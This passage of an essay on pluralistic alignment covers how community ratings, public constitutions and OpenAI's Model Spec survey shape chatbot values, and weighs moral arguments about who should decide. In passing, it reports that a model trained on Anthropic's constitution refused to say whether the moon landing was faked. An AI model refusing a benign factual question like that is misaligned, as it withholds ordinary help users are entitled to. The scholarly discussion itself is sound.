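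The models appeared much better at naming the community behind a set of comments and votes, with GPT-4o right 84% of the time. Without the votes, GPT-4o kept 92% of that accuracy, so it could evidently recognise a community from its subjects and vocabulary without knowing what its members valued. A model could likewise imitate the way a community talks without knowing its values.

For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring coverage and validity together. Coverage is the share of people's supported views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people support. If people support four views, and an answer includes three of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for adding views, including invented ones.

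OvertonBench, a 2025 benchmark of politically sensitive American questions, uses an AI judge to score how well an answer represents people. The judge's scores correlate at 0.88 with people's ratings. AI judges seem less reliable at judging how well an answer suits one person. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between people's ratings of personalised answers and the predictions of reward models or strong AI judges. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another about such answers.

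### Steering with few or no ratings

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) describes a way to steer models towards a group without asking its members anything. The researchers gave a pretrained model the name of a group and a set of questions, then searched for the answers that fitted together best. The search began with random answers and mostly kept changes that made each answer easier to predict from the others. The researchers then put the questions and the resulting answers into a chatbot's prompt as examples.

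With Llama 3.1 70B, these invented examples worked about as well as the groups' real majority answers. The chatbot predicted national opinions correctly 71.7% of the time with the invented examples and 71.2% with the real ones. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. On OvertonBench, where it had to write its own answers, it scored 4.29 with invented examples and 4.44 with real ones. Consistency mattered as well as accuracy, since equally accurate but less consistent examples did about eight points worse on both surveys.

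The method worked less well for some countries, with no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and worse results for Brazil. For Nigeria, the researchers then added real survey answers to the four questions the model was least certain about. Accuracy reached 70%, compared with 42% when they picked four questions at random. A community with little time could therefore improve a model's accuracy a lot by answering a few well-chosen questions.

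But these tests measure how well a model predicts a country's most common answer. A model that did this perfectly for Nigeria would give every Nigerian that answer. When no member of a group has supplied an answer, the values the model attributes to the group come from its pretraining data, which outsiders may have written.

### When two groups need different models

A developer should check how often communities disagree before building separate or adjustable models for them. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) checked for conflict between qualities of an answer rather than between communities. They trained models to balance helpfulness against a second quality, at several weights, and tested whether one model could improve both.

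When people had rated the answers, counting how often two qualities favoured different answers was a good way to predict, before training, whether a model would improve on both. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 2.7% of pairs, and every model improved on both. No model in the main experiment improved on both helpfulness and brevity, which conflicted in 77.4% of pairs. If two congregations preferred different answers in only about 3% of pairs, one model would probably suit both.

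When GPT-4 had rated the answers, the count of conflicting pairs did not predict the training results. Only 16–19% of pairs showed a conflict, yet no model improved on both qualities, partly because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, which lowered their scores. A community that used AI ratings to count conflicts could be misled.

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two ways to avoid training a new model for every possible balance: using the closest existing model, or blending the parameters of the two closest. Both helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained for the desired balance. Blending a devout model with a secular one may therefore not produce a good model for a mixed family.

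### Who decides which community a user belongs to

A developer can guess a user's community from her location, language or past conversations. In the town where 70% of users want a religious reply, always giving one satisfies 70% of them, so guessing which reply each user wants satisfies more users only if the guesses are right more than 70% of the time. The weak link between demographics and ratings in Raj's study suggests this may be difficult, although the study did not test religious preferences.

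The obvious alternative is to ask users what they want. Participants in PRISM-X were more favourable to methods that asked for their preferences than to those that inferred them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. A chatbot could ask the grieving user whether she would like something from a religious tradition, or her parish could offer a chatbot that she chooses to use. But somebody who has just lost a relative may not want to fill in a questionnaire, so one question at the right moment may be better than eight comparisons in advance.

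Even a correct label can lead to a stereotyped answer. A Catholic may want practical advice about a funeral and find an unprompted prayer irritating. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide the differences within a group. Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which groups hardly differ, because if a steered model gives different answers to those questions, the differences are false. They also distinguish changing a model's answers from improving them, since a label may change the answers a lot without bringing them closer to what members of the group say.

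People also belong to several groups at once. With five characteristics of four categories each, there are 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 raters would average about ten per combination. Lin and Wei had some success treating a person as a combination of communities. Their small model, trained on Reddit communities' preferences, predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model that only had a demographic description in its prompt. Profiles that combined several identities worked best. Different identities mattered for different subjects, with religion more useful for questions about citizenship and social status for questions about the role of government. Learned descriptions such as Poddar and colleagues' *z* avoid the categories, but users may find it harder to see or correct what a list of numbers implies about them.

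### Small communities

Small communities may gain the least from adjustable models, even though a single model built for everyone is most likely to overlook them. On CommunityBench, models were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers. Giving the models raw conversations instead of a summary improved the results, so a small community could get better results by supplying examples of its members' conversations.

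The cost of training is a smaller obstacle than it was, because developers can leave a large model unchanged and train a small add-on for each community, as Tsoi and Dönmez did for each balance of qualities. Putting a description in the prompt needs no training, but it makes every conversation more expensive. In PRISM-X, this method used 38 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the trained models did, and people liked the results less.

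Competition could also give developers a reason to serve such groups. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which several companies each want to influence users for their own ends. If companies can treat each user differently, and some weighted mixture of the companies' interests matches each user's, competition forces them to serve every user almost as well as a fully aligned company would. If each company must offer everyone the same model, all of them may withhold useful information, because what helps one user may lead another to act in a way the company dislikes. The proof assumes that users can tell which model serves them best and are free to choose it, but a small language community with only one usable chatbot would not have that choice.

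### Imitating a group

A steered model may still only reproduce the answers a community's members give in a survey, without following the reasons behind them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that evidence about answers cannot establish the reasons. This matters in new situations. For example, a model that has learned that a congregation prefers religious condolences might offer one after a suicide or to a child, when its members would choose their words differently.

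Ratings from members are better evidence than a label, but they cover only the situations the members saw. A congregation could test a model on unfamiliar cases by having members compare its replies with ones written by other members, without knowing which were which. Members could also explain their judgements, to help the developer tell whether the model had misunderstood their values or only chosen the wrong words.

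## Letting communities write the rules instead of rating answers

Instead of rating condolences, members of a congregation could state a rule, such as "Offer a prayer only if the person has mentioned a faith." The rule would also cover situations that never came up in the ratings. A developer can put a community's rules into a constitution that a model applies when rating candidate answers, or use them to revise its existing rulebook.

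People who write rules can express wishes they cannot express by choosing between answers. They can set a condition, forbid something that none of the candidate answers contains, or ask a model to stay neutral on a subject they feel strongly about. Other people can read the rule and argue with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts this openness with the "opaque choices by crowdworkers" behind RLHF. But it is hard to foresee how a rule will work in practice. Two townspeople who both want a chatbot to be respectful may expect opposite answers when a mourner asks whether her priest was right to refuse a funeral.

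Writing rules also takes less of a community's time, because one rule can apply to any number of answers. In the largest early project, about 1,000 people cast about 38,000 quick votes on short statements. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset needed about six times as many judgements, each a choice among four full answers. Staff take on some of the saved work when they sort, merge and reword what people wrote.

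The main drawback is that a model or the developer's staff, instead of a community rater, decides what a word such as "respectful" means for a particular answer. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a significant gap between abstract norms and requirements that engineers can check. One way to fill it is to bring in specialists. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), members of the public set the aims and experts turned them into rules. In a mental health trial, about 96% of the public agreed with the aims, and scores based on the rules correlated at 0.84 with human experts' assessments. The public might still have objected to some of the experts' rules.

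### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the resulting model was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants proposed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and any that were irrelevant, offensive or too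 unclear, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers used a score that rewards agreement across groups. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, then multiplied each statement's estimated rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

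Suppose 60% of the grieving user's town is devout, and 95% of the devout and 30% of everyone else support the rule "Offer a prayer to anyone who is grieving." That is 69% of the town, but the rule scores only 0.29. "Offer a prayer only if the person has mentioned a faith", with 85% and 90% support, scores 0.77 and passes the cut-off. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the collective process a kind of majority rule, but this score protects a minority more than a majority vote would. The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it split the devout into two groups with identical views, the second rule would score 0.65 and miss the cut-off, even though nobody had changed their mind.

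Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for the rating model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half of the ideas in the finished constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

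Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human ratings, so the public's principles did not replace raters altogether. The two models did about equally well at mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness. The one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. On harmlessness, the authors report a lead of 22 points for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which means that raters would choose it about 53% of the time. (Their table labels the same row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.)

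The most surprising difference was that the model trained on the public's constitution matched Americans' survey answers about politics two to three percentage points less well, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's principles on impartiality encouraged the model to decline to give an opinion more often. What people want a chatbot to say can therefore differ from what they believe. A devout person may want a chatbot to stay neutral about religion, which a chatbot trained to imitate her survey answers would not do.

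These tests do not show how closely the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles in their constitutions.

The researchers also made several choices that affected what the public could decide. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, although they doubt that these made much difference among 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An assistant with access to email could do so today, so the public might now have a decision to make. They also gave every principle equal weight and left the model to handle conflicts between them. For example, participants could not decide whether a principle favouring comfort should outweigh one favouring impartiality when a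 widow asks whether her husband is in heaven.

A local community would have had very little influence on this process. A town with 20,000 adults would have a member in only about one in 13 national samples of this size. Its views could reach the final rules only if they were also acceptable to both opinion groups that the software found nationwide.

The experiment did have a small effect on a product. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model.

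### Smaller groups and local norms

The participants in Anthropic's experiment voted without discussing the statements or seeing examples of how a model behaved. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion and examples could have led to more considered principles. Google DeepMind's STELA project, which Bergman and colleagues published in 2024, held discussions about chatbot answers with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to learn what each group wanted from such systems.

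Writing rules through small-group discussion suits a local community better than a national vote does. Members can connect an answer to their own experience, and a norm that matters to them does not need approval from the rest of the country. But discussion takes more time per person than voting, and confident speakers can sway a small group.

Some projects in 2026 collected norms or judgements from particular countries. Muthugala and colleagues' list of Sri Lankan values comes closest to a national constitution, but it led only to research models. People in 12 countries supplied judgements for CuBEs, but these led only to a test. Neither project gave participants any say over a chatbot that people in their country already use.

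### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried combining ratings with rules by asking people to judge answers and using their judgements to revise its Model Spec. About 1,000 people who could read English took part, across 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model write three of the four answers to reflect different opinions, which helps avoid near-identical candidates.

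The participants ranked answers but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open to interpretation and that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training rather than from the Spec.

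Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested edits and checked whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted edits, and a model then checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the proposed rules.

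OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OwnYourAI's commercial summary of the project, lists the decisions on three of the proposals.

| What many participants wanted | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | Model Spec of 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | Allowed, with the new wording |
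| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale targeting | Forbidden |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had done more research and product work | Forbidden outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |

The adopted change was mainly a clarification, since the earlier wording already allowed general persuasive political content. The other two changes would have altered what the Spec permits. OpenAI had good reason to be careful about tailored political content, because participants judged each answer in isolation. Someone who accepts one persuasive letter may still object to a million of them, each written for a different voter. OpenAI's rules for political campaigns also prohibit individualised messages, even if a person reviews them first.

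Even when OpenAI moved in the direction people wanted, it is hard to tell how much the survey influenced it. Fortune (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had changed course on erotic material and would allow adults more freedom. But in the Spec published later that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the Spec's first version in 2024. The same edition includes a rule that models should respond supportively to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, as the researcher had proposed, but OpenAI did not state in it where the rule came from. OpenAI also did not measure whether the survey changed ChatGPT's answers.

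### Criteria for a single question

The same participants also helped write more specific rules. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI showed participants six criteria for answering each prompt and had them rate each one from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Participants could also write their own criteria. After removing unusable material, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

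They published the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting views and weights each criterion as follows:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

Each criterion that a participant wrote has only one rating, her own. If she gives it a 10, it counts as much as a supplied criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, because the average rating is multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters, and the fourth root of 16 is 2. A strong view that only one person expressed can therefore still affect the score.

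The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version omits both but includes simple analogies and a note on gender equality. A Senegalese reader might find the Islamic context the most useful of these.

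In another prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four core criteria was that the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. Many people would support this, but a conservative religious parent who asked for help explaining the family's beliefs would get an explanation of someone else's beliefs. Because the criterion is written down, such a parent can find it and object to it. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing a disputed criterion to see whether the ranking of models changes, which is harder to do with a reward model.

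In a follow-up study, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two new answers a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore reflect the group's preferences better than they predict an individual member's. The researchers used the criteria to compare versions of GPT-5. They present the scores as a diagnostic tool because a higher score is not always better.

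### How much power developers handed over

A company can consult the public without giving up any control. Ovadya and colleagues define six levels, based on which decisions a democratic process makes. The examples here apply these levels to the grieving user's town.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rule on condolences |
| 1 | Informs the company | Townspeople make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
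| 2 | Specifies the decision | Townspeople write the rule, and the company can change or veto it only by a procedure it set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must use the town's rule if it is lawful and technically possible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | The town gets a binding vote whenever the company plans to release a new model |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | The town also decides when to hold votes and how they work |

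Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, along with Meta's Community Forums, in which a representative group advises the company on AI. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by deciding beforehand how it would merge, edit and reject statements, and level 3 by promising to adopt the result. OpenAI's survey also fits level 1, because the company chose the prompts, drafted the rules and decided which to accept.

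At level 1 the engineering team still makes the final judgement, but companies and researchers sometimes describe these processes more ambitiously. *Positive Alignment* (2026) presents public processes as a way to validate a constitution as the judgement of the wider community rather than that of a small engineering team. OpenAI writes that mechanisms such as collective alignment "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used. A company that implied the community made the final judgement would be committing what Coyne calls misattribution.

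A higher level is not always better, because the process may be poor. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts, reaches level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they have time to deliberate, and whether the company can bind itself to the outcome. If only one congregation took part in the town's vote, a binding result would leave everyone else worse off than a recommendation would.

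The levels also leave open who should take part. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, considers several groups, including a chatbot's users, paid participants in studies and polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Users' conversations with a chatbot show how they use it, but not why or what happened afterwards. They also leave out anyone in the town who gave up on the chatbot after a tactless reply. Researchers can ask study participants more detailed questions, but academic studies typically pay at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is unclear how this affects who volunteers.

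Dai proposes turning the public's experiences into evaluations that can influence the people who control AI. By the standard of the levels, this gives the public no power, but people can do it without being invited. The town could collect the questions that mourners ask, have its members judge several chatbots' replies, and publish the results. A developer could ignore the results, but it would not have chosen the questions or removed inconvenient answers.

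### Agreement and truth

Choosing principles by agreement may favor what is popular over what is true. Suppose 97% of one group and 96% of another support the principle "The AI should be truthful", while 95% and 55% support "The AI should say that vaccines do not cause autism." The first scores 0.93 for group-aware consensus and the second 0.52. With Anthropic's cut-off, the constitution would include the first principle but leave out the second, even though vaccines do not cause autism, because one group was divided about it.

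The model's answer about vaccines then depends on how it interprets "truthful", and so largely on its earlier training. That answer may well be correct, but the public has not decided the case on which it disagreed. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among their participants and take it as a sign of common ground, but the participants may have agreed partly because the statements were so general. The researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI's participants, who judged specific answers, differed from the Spec most on contentious subjects such as politics and conspiracy theories.

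Some evidence suggests that the public does not want a model to treat popularity as truth. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained at length why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. This is one of a few examples the researchers picked out, but it fits the public's emphasis on objectivity.

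The risk is greater if people vote on the facts themselves, or if a developer keeps updating a model to match its users' approval. It would be safer to let a community decide how a model handles disputed claims and leave the truth of those claims to evidence. The town could ask for a chatbot that flags contested views and presents the strongest objections to them. It could also ask that the chatbot reason from a user's own premises without reopening the argument each time. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong could then get help planning a funeral meal, even if nine in ten of her neighbours disagree.

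## Whether a community is entitled to set a model's values

A developer could teach a model a town's values exactly without showing that the model should have them. The same methods could teach it the values of a committee of philosophers or a criminal gang. RLHF and constitutional AI are techniques for putting values into a model, and either can be used with values that experts or the public choose. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that people often treat these techniques as ways of deciding which values a model should have.

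Experiments can show whether a model learns its raters' values, but deciding who should set its values takes a moral argument. The experimental results still affect how much is at stake, because a right to supply ratings is worth little if the ratings hardly change the model. There are three main moral arguments in favour of local raters.

### What members know

One argument starts from local knowledge:

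1. Some of the harm a model can do is visible mainly to people who know a community from the inside.
2. A developer should find out about such harm and train the model to avoid it.
3. Members' ratings are a good way to find out.
4. Therefore, a developer should train the model on members' ratings.

Standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, supports the first premise. It holds that people's social position affects what they notice, and that disadvantaged people can sometimes see what others miss. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, give the example of primate researchers, who long explained social hierarchies mainly by what male animals did. The bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. González Barman and colleagues argue that comparing several points of view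 exposes the blind spots in each, so a varied group of raters should produce a fairer model that also makes fewer errors.

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, add that values are *situated*, meaning that people hold and apply them in particular circumstances. They criticise developers for relying on universal descriptions of values. Among other changes, they propose recording raters' and users' judgements along with the situations they are judging, and letting a model adapt to the situation in which someone uses it.

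The argument from local knowledge is convincing about harm, but it doesn't justify local control. A town's few Muslim families may know better than their neighbors which condolences would hurt a Muslim mourner. To learn about such harm, as Coyne observes, a developer needs a wide range of raters rather than a proportional sample of the population. A local majority may also know very little about the harm it does to people it looks down on.

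Outsiders can also apply a community's knowledge once a developer has learned it, such as the fact that a phrase is insulting. Aquilina and colleagues found that members were only slightly better than outsiders at matching their own group's verdicts. Members' knowledge therefore gives them a strong claim to be consulted, but it does not entitle them to decide. Even their evidence is limited if values depend on the situation, because a rater comparing condolences on a screen is not in mourning.

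### Governing one's own affairs

A second argument appeals to self-government, and would give members a say even if they knew nothing that outsiders did not:

1. A community should decide matters that mainly affect its own members, unless only a larger body can handle them well.
2. How a chatbot talks to members about death, family or faith mainly affects those members.
3. Therefore, the community should decide how the chatbot talks to them about these subjects.

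The first premise is a version of the principle of subsidiarity, which Pope Pius XI set out in 1931 in Catholic social teaching. The Treaty on European Union now contains a legal form of it. The Union may act outside the areas where it alone has power only if its member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves. The principle has practical advantages, since people who live with a decision are more likely to notice when it goes wrong, and a local mistake does less damage than a continental one.

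But subsidiarity also implies that the town should leave to a congregation whatever the congregation can decide, and to a mourner whatever she can decide for herself. If a chatbot can ask her whether she wants a prayer, subsidiarity favours asking her over training the model on her neighbours' ratings. A community's claim is stronger where individuals cannot each choose for themselves, as with the chatbot in a public library or a model's default responses when it has no information about the user.

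A right to govern one's own affairs is different from a right to control someone else's product. Steingrüber and Baum compare a model whose values some users reject to a supermarket that sells only vegan food. Customers who want meat can shop elsewhere, so the shop has not taken away their freedom. The comparison fails when users have no alternative, such as when only one chatbot works well in a small language, or when a council requires residents to use a particular chatbot to arrange a burial. In such cases the company has something closer to public power, and the people subject to it have a better claim to a say.

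### Why developers should not decide alone

The third argument concerns the power of developers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people hold conflicting values, and nobody can prove to all the others that their own are correct.
2. It is wrong to impose values on people who reasonably reject them, unless a fair procedure justifies doing so.
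3. A few developers who choose the values of a powerful model by themselves impose those values without a fair procedure.
4. Therefore, developers should not choose by themselves.

Gabriel thinks this would hold even if someone discovered the true moral theory, because evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone else of it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different outlooks could accept, and considers three ways to find them. The first two come from the philosopher John Rawls. One is to look for principles that people could all endorse for their own separate religious or philosophical reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Another is to ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views, for instance by voting and discussion.

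This argument limits what developers may do, but it does not entitle locals to decide instead. If a devout majority's ratings determined what the chatbot told every mourner in the town, the majority would replace the developers in imposing values on the secular minority. Behind the veil of ignorance, a person who did not know whether she was devout would probably prefer a chatbot that asks about her beliefs first to one trained on either group's ratings.

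Steingrüber and Baum ask whether a model imposes anything at all. A chatbot that will not write in gender-sensitive language does not order anyone to stop using such language, so they think the more pressing worry is coercion, meaning the restriction of people's freedom to act as they wish. A case for public control based on this worry would have to show that a model's values can coerce its users, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not avoid it in some other way.

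They find difficulties with all four. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce people who can easily order it through another assistant, so a choice of differently trained models might solve the problem without a vote. Democratic procedures themselves depend on values, such as equal votes, that some people reject. The rules that everyone can accept may be too minimal to guide a model, in which case somebody has to add to them, which again imposes values that some people don't accept.

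Experts might also be able to justify a choice without being certain of it. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who recommend weighing each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that an unprompted prayer is a small kindness, worth 1, and a 30% chance that it is a serious intrusion, worth −5. The expected value is

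0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8

so the developer should leave the prayer out, even though it is probably harmless. Gabriel's answer to methods of this kind is that other people may reasonably assign different probabilities, and would then have no reason to accept the result. The rule can make a developer's choice less arbitrary, but it does not give users a reason to regard the choice as theirs.

### Minorities within the community

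All three arguments treat a community as if its members agreed, and the political theorist Susan Moller Okin spent years showing what this can hide. In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she insists that anyone claiming rights for a group must make sure its women are consulted, not only "the elders or the men".

One of Okin's cases comes from India, where religious communities have their own marriage laws. A lawyer divorced his 73-year-old wife after 40 years of marriage and five children, and under the religious rules he owed her support for only a few months. The Supreme Court ordered him to pay more. After an outcry that the court was interfering in Muslim law, the government passed an act in 1986 that, in her account, overturned the judgment. Indian courts have since interpreted the act more generously toward divorced women. If a woman in this position asked a chatbot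 trained on local ratings what her husband owed her, the answer could depend on whether most of the raters were husbands.

Okin also uses the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who can easily leave a relationship have more influence within it. A wife who cannot get a divorce on equal terms has less say in the marriage, and perhaps less freedom to tell a researcher what she thinks. The political theorist Spinner-Halev describes the same danger in institutions, where rights for a group often become powers for its leaders. A policy that is just between groups can therefore be unjust to some of their members.

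In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka tried to answer this objection by distinguishing two kinds of claim a group can make. *External protections* shield the group from the larger society's decisions, while *internal restrictions* limit its own members' freedom in order to preserve its traditions. Kymlicka defends many external protections but generally rejects internal restrictions. By this test, a community could ask that a model learn its language properly and stop describing its funeral customs as backward, but not that the model hide from a young woman how to leave the congregation or refuse a marriage.

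Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, therefore thinks Okin and Kymlicka disagree less about philosophy than about facts, mainly how often and how seriously group rights harm women. Okin thinks Kymlicka underestimates this harm because much of the control over women happens in private, where formal rights do not reach. Ratings could have the same weakness. A model might never tell a woman to obey her husband, yet learn from local ratings to answer every complaint about him with advice to be patient.

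Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, would give groups no special rights, but he would also stop the state from reforming them. In his view, a group's authority over its members lasts only as long as they go along with it, and they must always be free to leave. He admits that this leaves elites in charge and that some families will bully their daughters. He replies that elites can also capture a central authority and then do harm on a larger scale. He cites the Australian governments that took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, mostly with good intentions.

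Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving a family, which makes Kukathas's position more attractive here than in marriage law. A woman who distrusts her congregation's chatbot can switch to another, but only if she knows it exists, it works in her language, and nobody is checking her phone. These conditions are least likely to hold for the people who most need to leave.

Okin's demand for consultation is compatible with either view, and a developer can meet it with little effort. The developer can recruit women, young people and non-believers separately, hide their ratings from community leaders, and check whether their judgements differ from everyone else's before combining them.

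### Who counts as a member

A community cannot vote on who belongs to it until someone has decided who may take part in that vote. Territory and nationality are the usual ways to define a *demos*, the people entitled to decide. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that they make sense mainly as rough stand-ins for shared interests, so it would be better to include everyone whose interests a decision might affect. Because no one can know in advance which decisions a group will make, he concludes that this principle would include practically everyone in the world.

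For a chatbot, the people whose membership is uncertain include commuters, children, emigrants and new residents of a town. Former members of a congregation are especially difficult to classify, because they may know more than anyone about the harm it does, but the congregation would say they no longer belong. Suppose 70% of its 800 current members want the religious reply, compared with 20% of 200 people who have left. Including the former members reduces support from 70% to 60%, and on a more divisive question they could reverse the result. Whoever decides who counts as a member therefore has some control over the result, and at present that is usually the developer.

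Countries make decisions without perfect boundaries, so the objection goes too far if it means that a group needs one before it may decide anything. A developer can still avoid choosing a boundary to get a particular result by saying in advance whom it will recruit and why, and by reporting whether the verdict changes when it includes people on the margins. It can also use different boundaries for different questions. Current members have the best claim to decide which prayer a parish chatbot offers, but former members should help judge how it talks to someone who is thinking of leaving.

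### Raters whom nobody chose

Belonging to a community does not by itself make a person its representative. A resident who signs up for paid rating work has no mandate from her neighbours, who do not know her name and cannot replace her. Coyne also holds that a lone rater has no authority.

Defenders of random selection answer that representatives do not always have to be elected. Courts choose jurors by lot, and some philosophers would choose legislators that way. But if 5% of a town belongs to a minority, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including no one from that minority, so a small panel may need to reserve places for minorities.

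Another problem is that the developer pays the raters and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that make decisions independently of them or even supervise them, and that a developer could treat its raters in the same way. The developer would then have to leave the raters' decisions alone even when it disliked them. Without such independence, raters can still give evidence of what people in the town find offensive, but the developer cannot claim that the town made the decision.

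### When the model affects other people

Even if a town gave a panel a mandate to set its model's values, the panel would have no mandate from other people the model affects. Residents may use the model to write letters to a neighbouring town, judge job applicants or answer questions about people such as the Badjao, whose exclusion a local majority might be willing to justify.

Gabriel gives three reasons why a society's own principles of justice are not enough to guide AI. Some oppressive practices have majority support. Decent groups with different moral outlooks come into conflict, so a separate standard for each would not keep the peace between them. And AI may be hard to divide by territory, just as the internet has kept many of its original design principles despite governments' attempts to control it locally.

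*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to limit the problem. When a system has little effect on others, people who disagree can each use a different one. When its effects on others are seriously harmful, everyone with a stake needs to negotiate common rules. A prayer in a private condolence message is an example of the first case, and a model that screens tenants is an example of the second.

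The distinction is one of degree, since even private advice can affect other people. When a father asks how to respond to his gay son, only the father is using the model, but the son may have more at stake. A developer should therefore consider whom an answer affects as well as who reads it.

### How well preferences reveal values

A panel's ratings might fail to express its community's values even if the panel were perfectly representative and its ratings affected nobody else. A rating does not record the reasons behind it, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept. What people say they prefer also depends on the question. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but this does not show that they would think a company should offer one after considering the effect on authors.

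People's preferences also adapt to what they have been able to expect. A widow who has heard all her life that widows should not remarry may prefer a reply that repeats this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this preference is no more informed or rational than the one she might have formed elsewhere, so satisfying it does not necessarily serve her.

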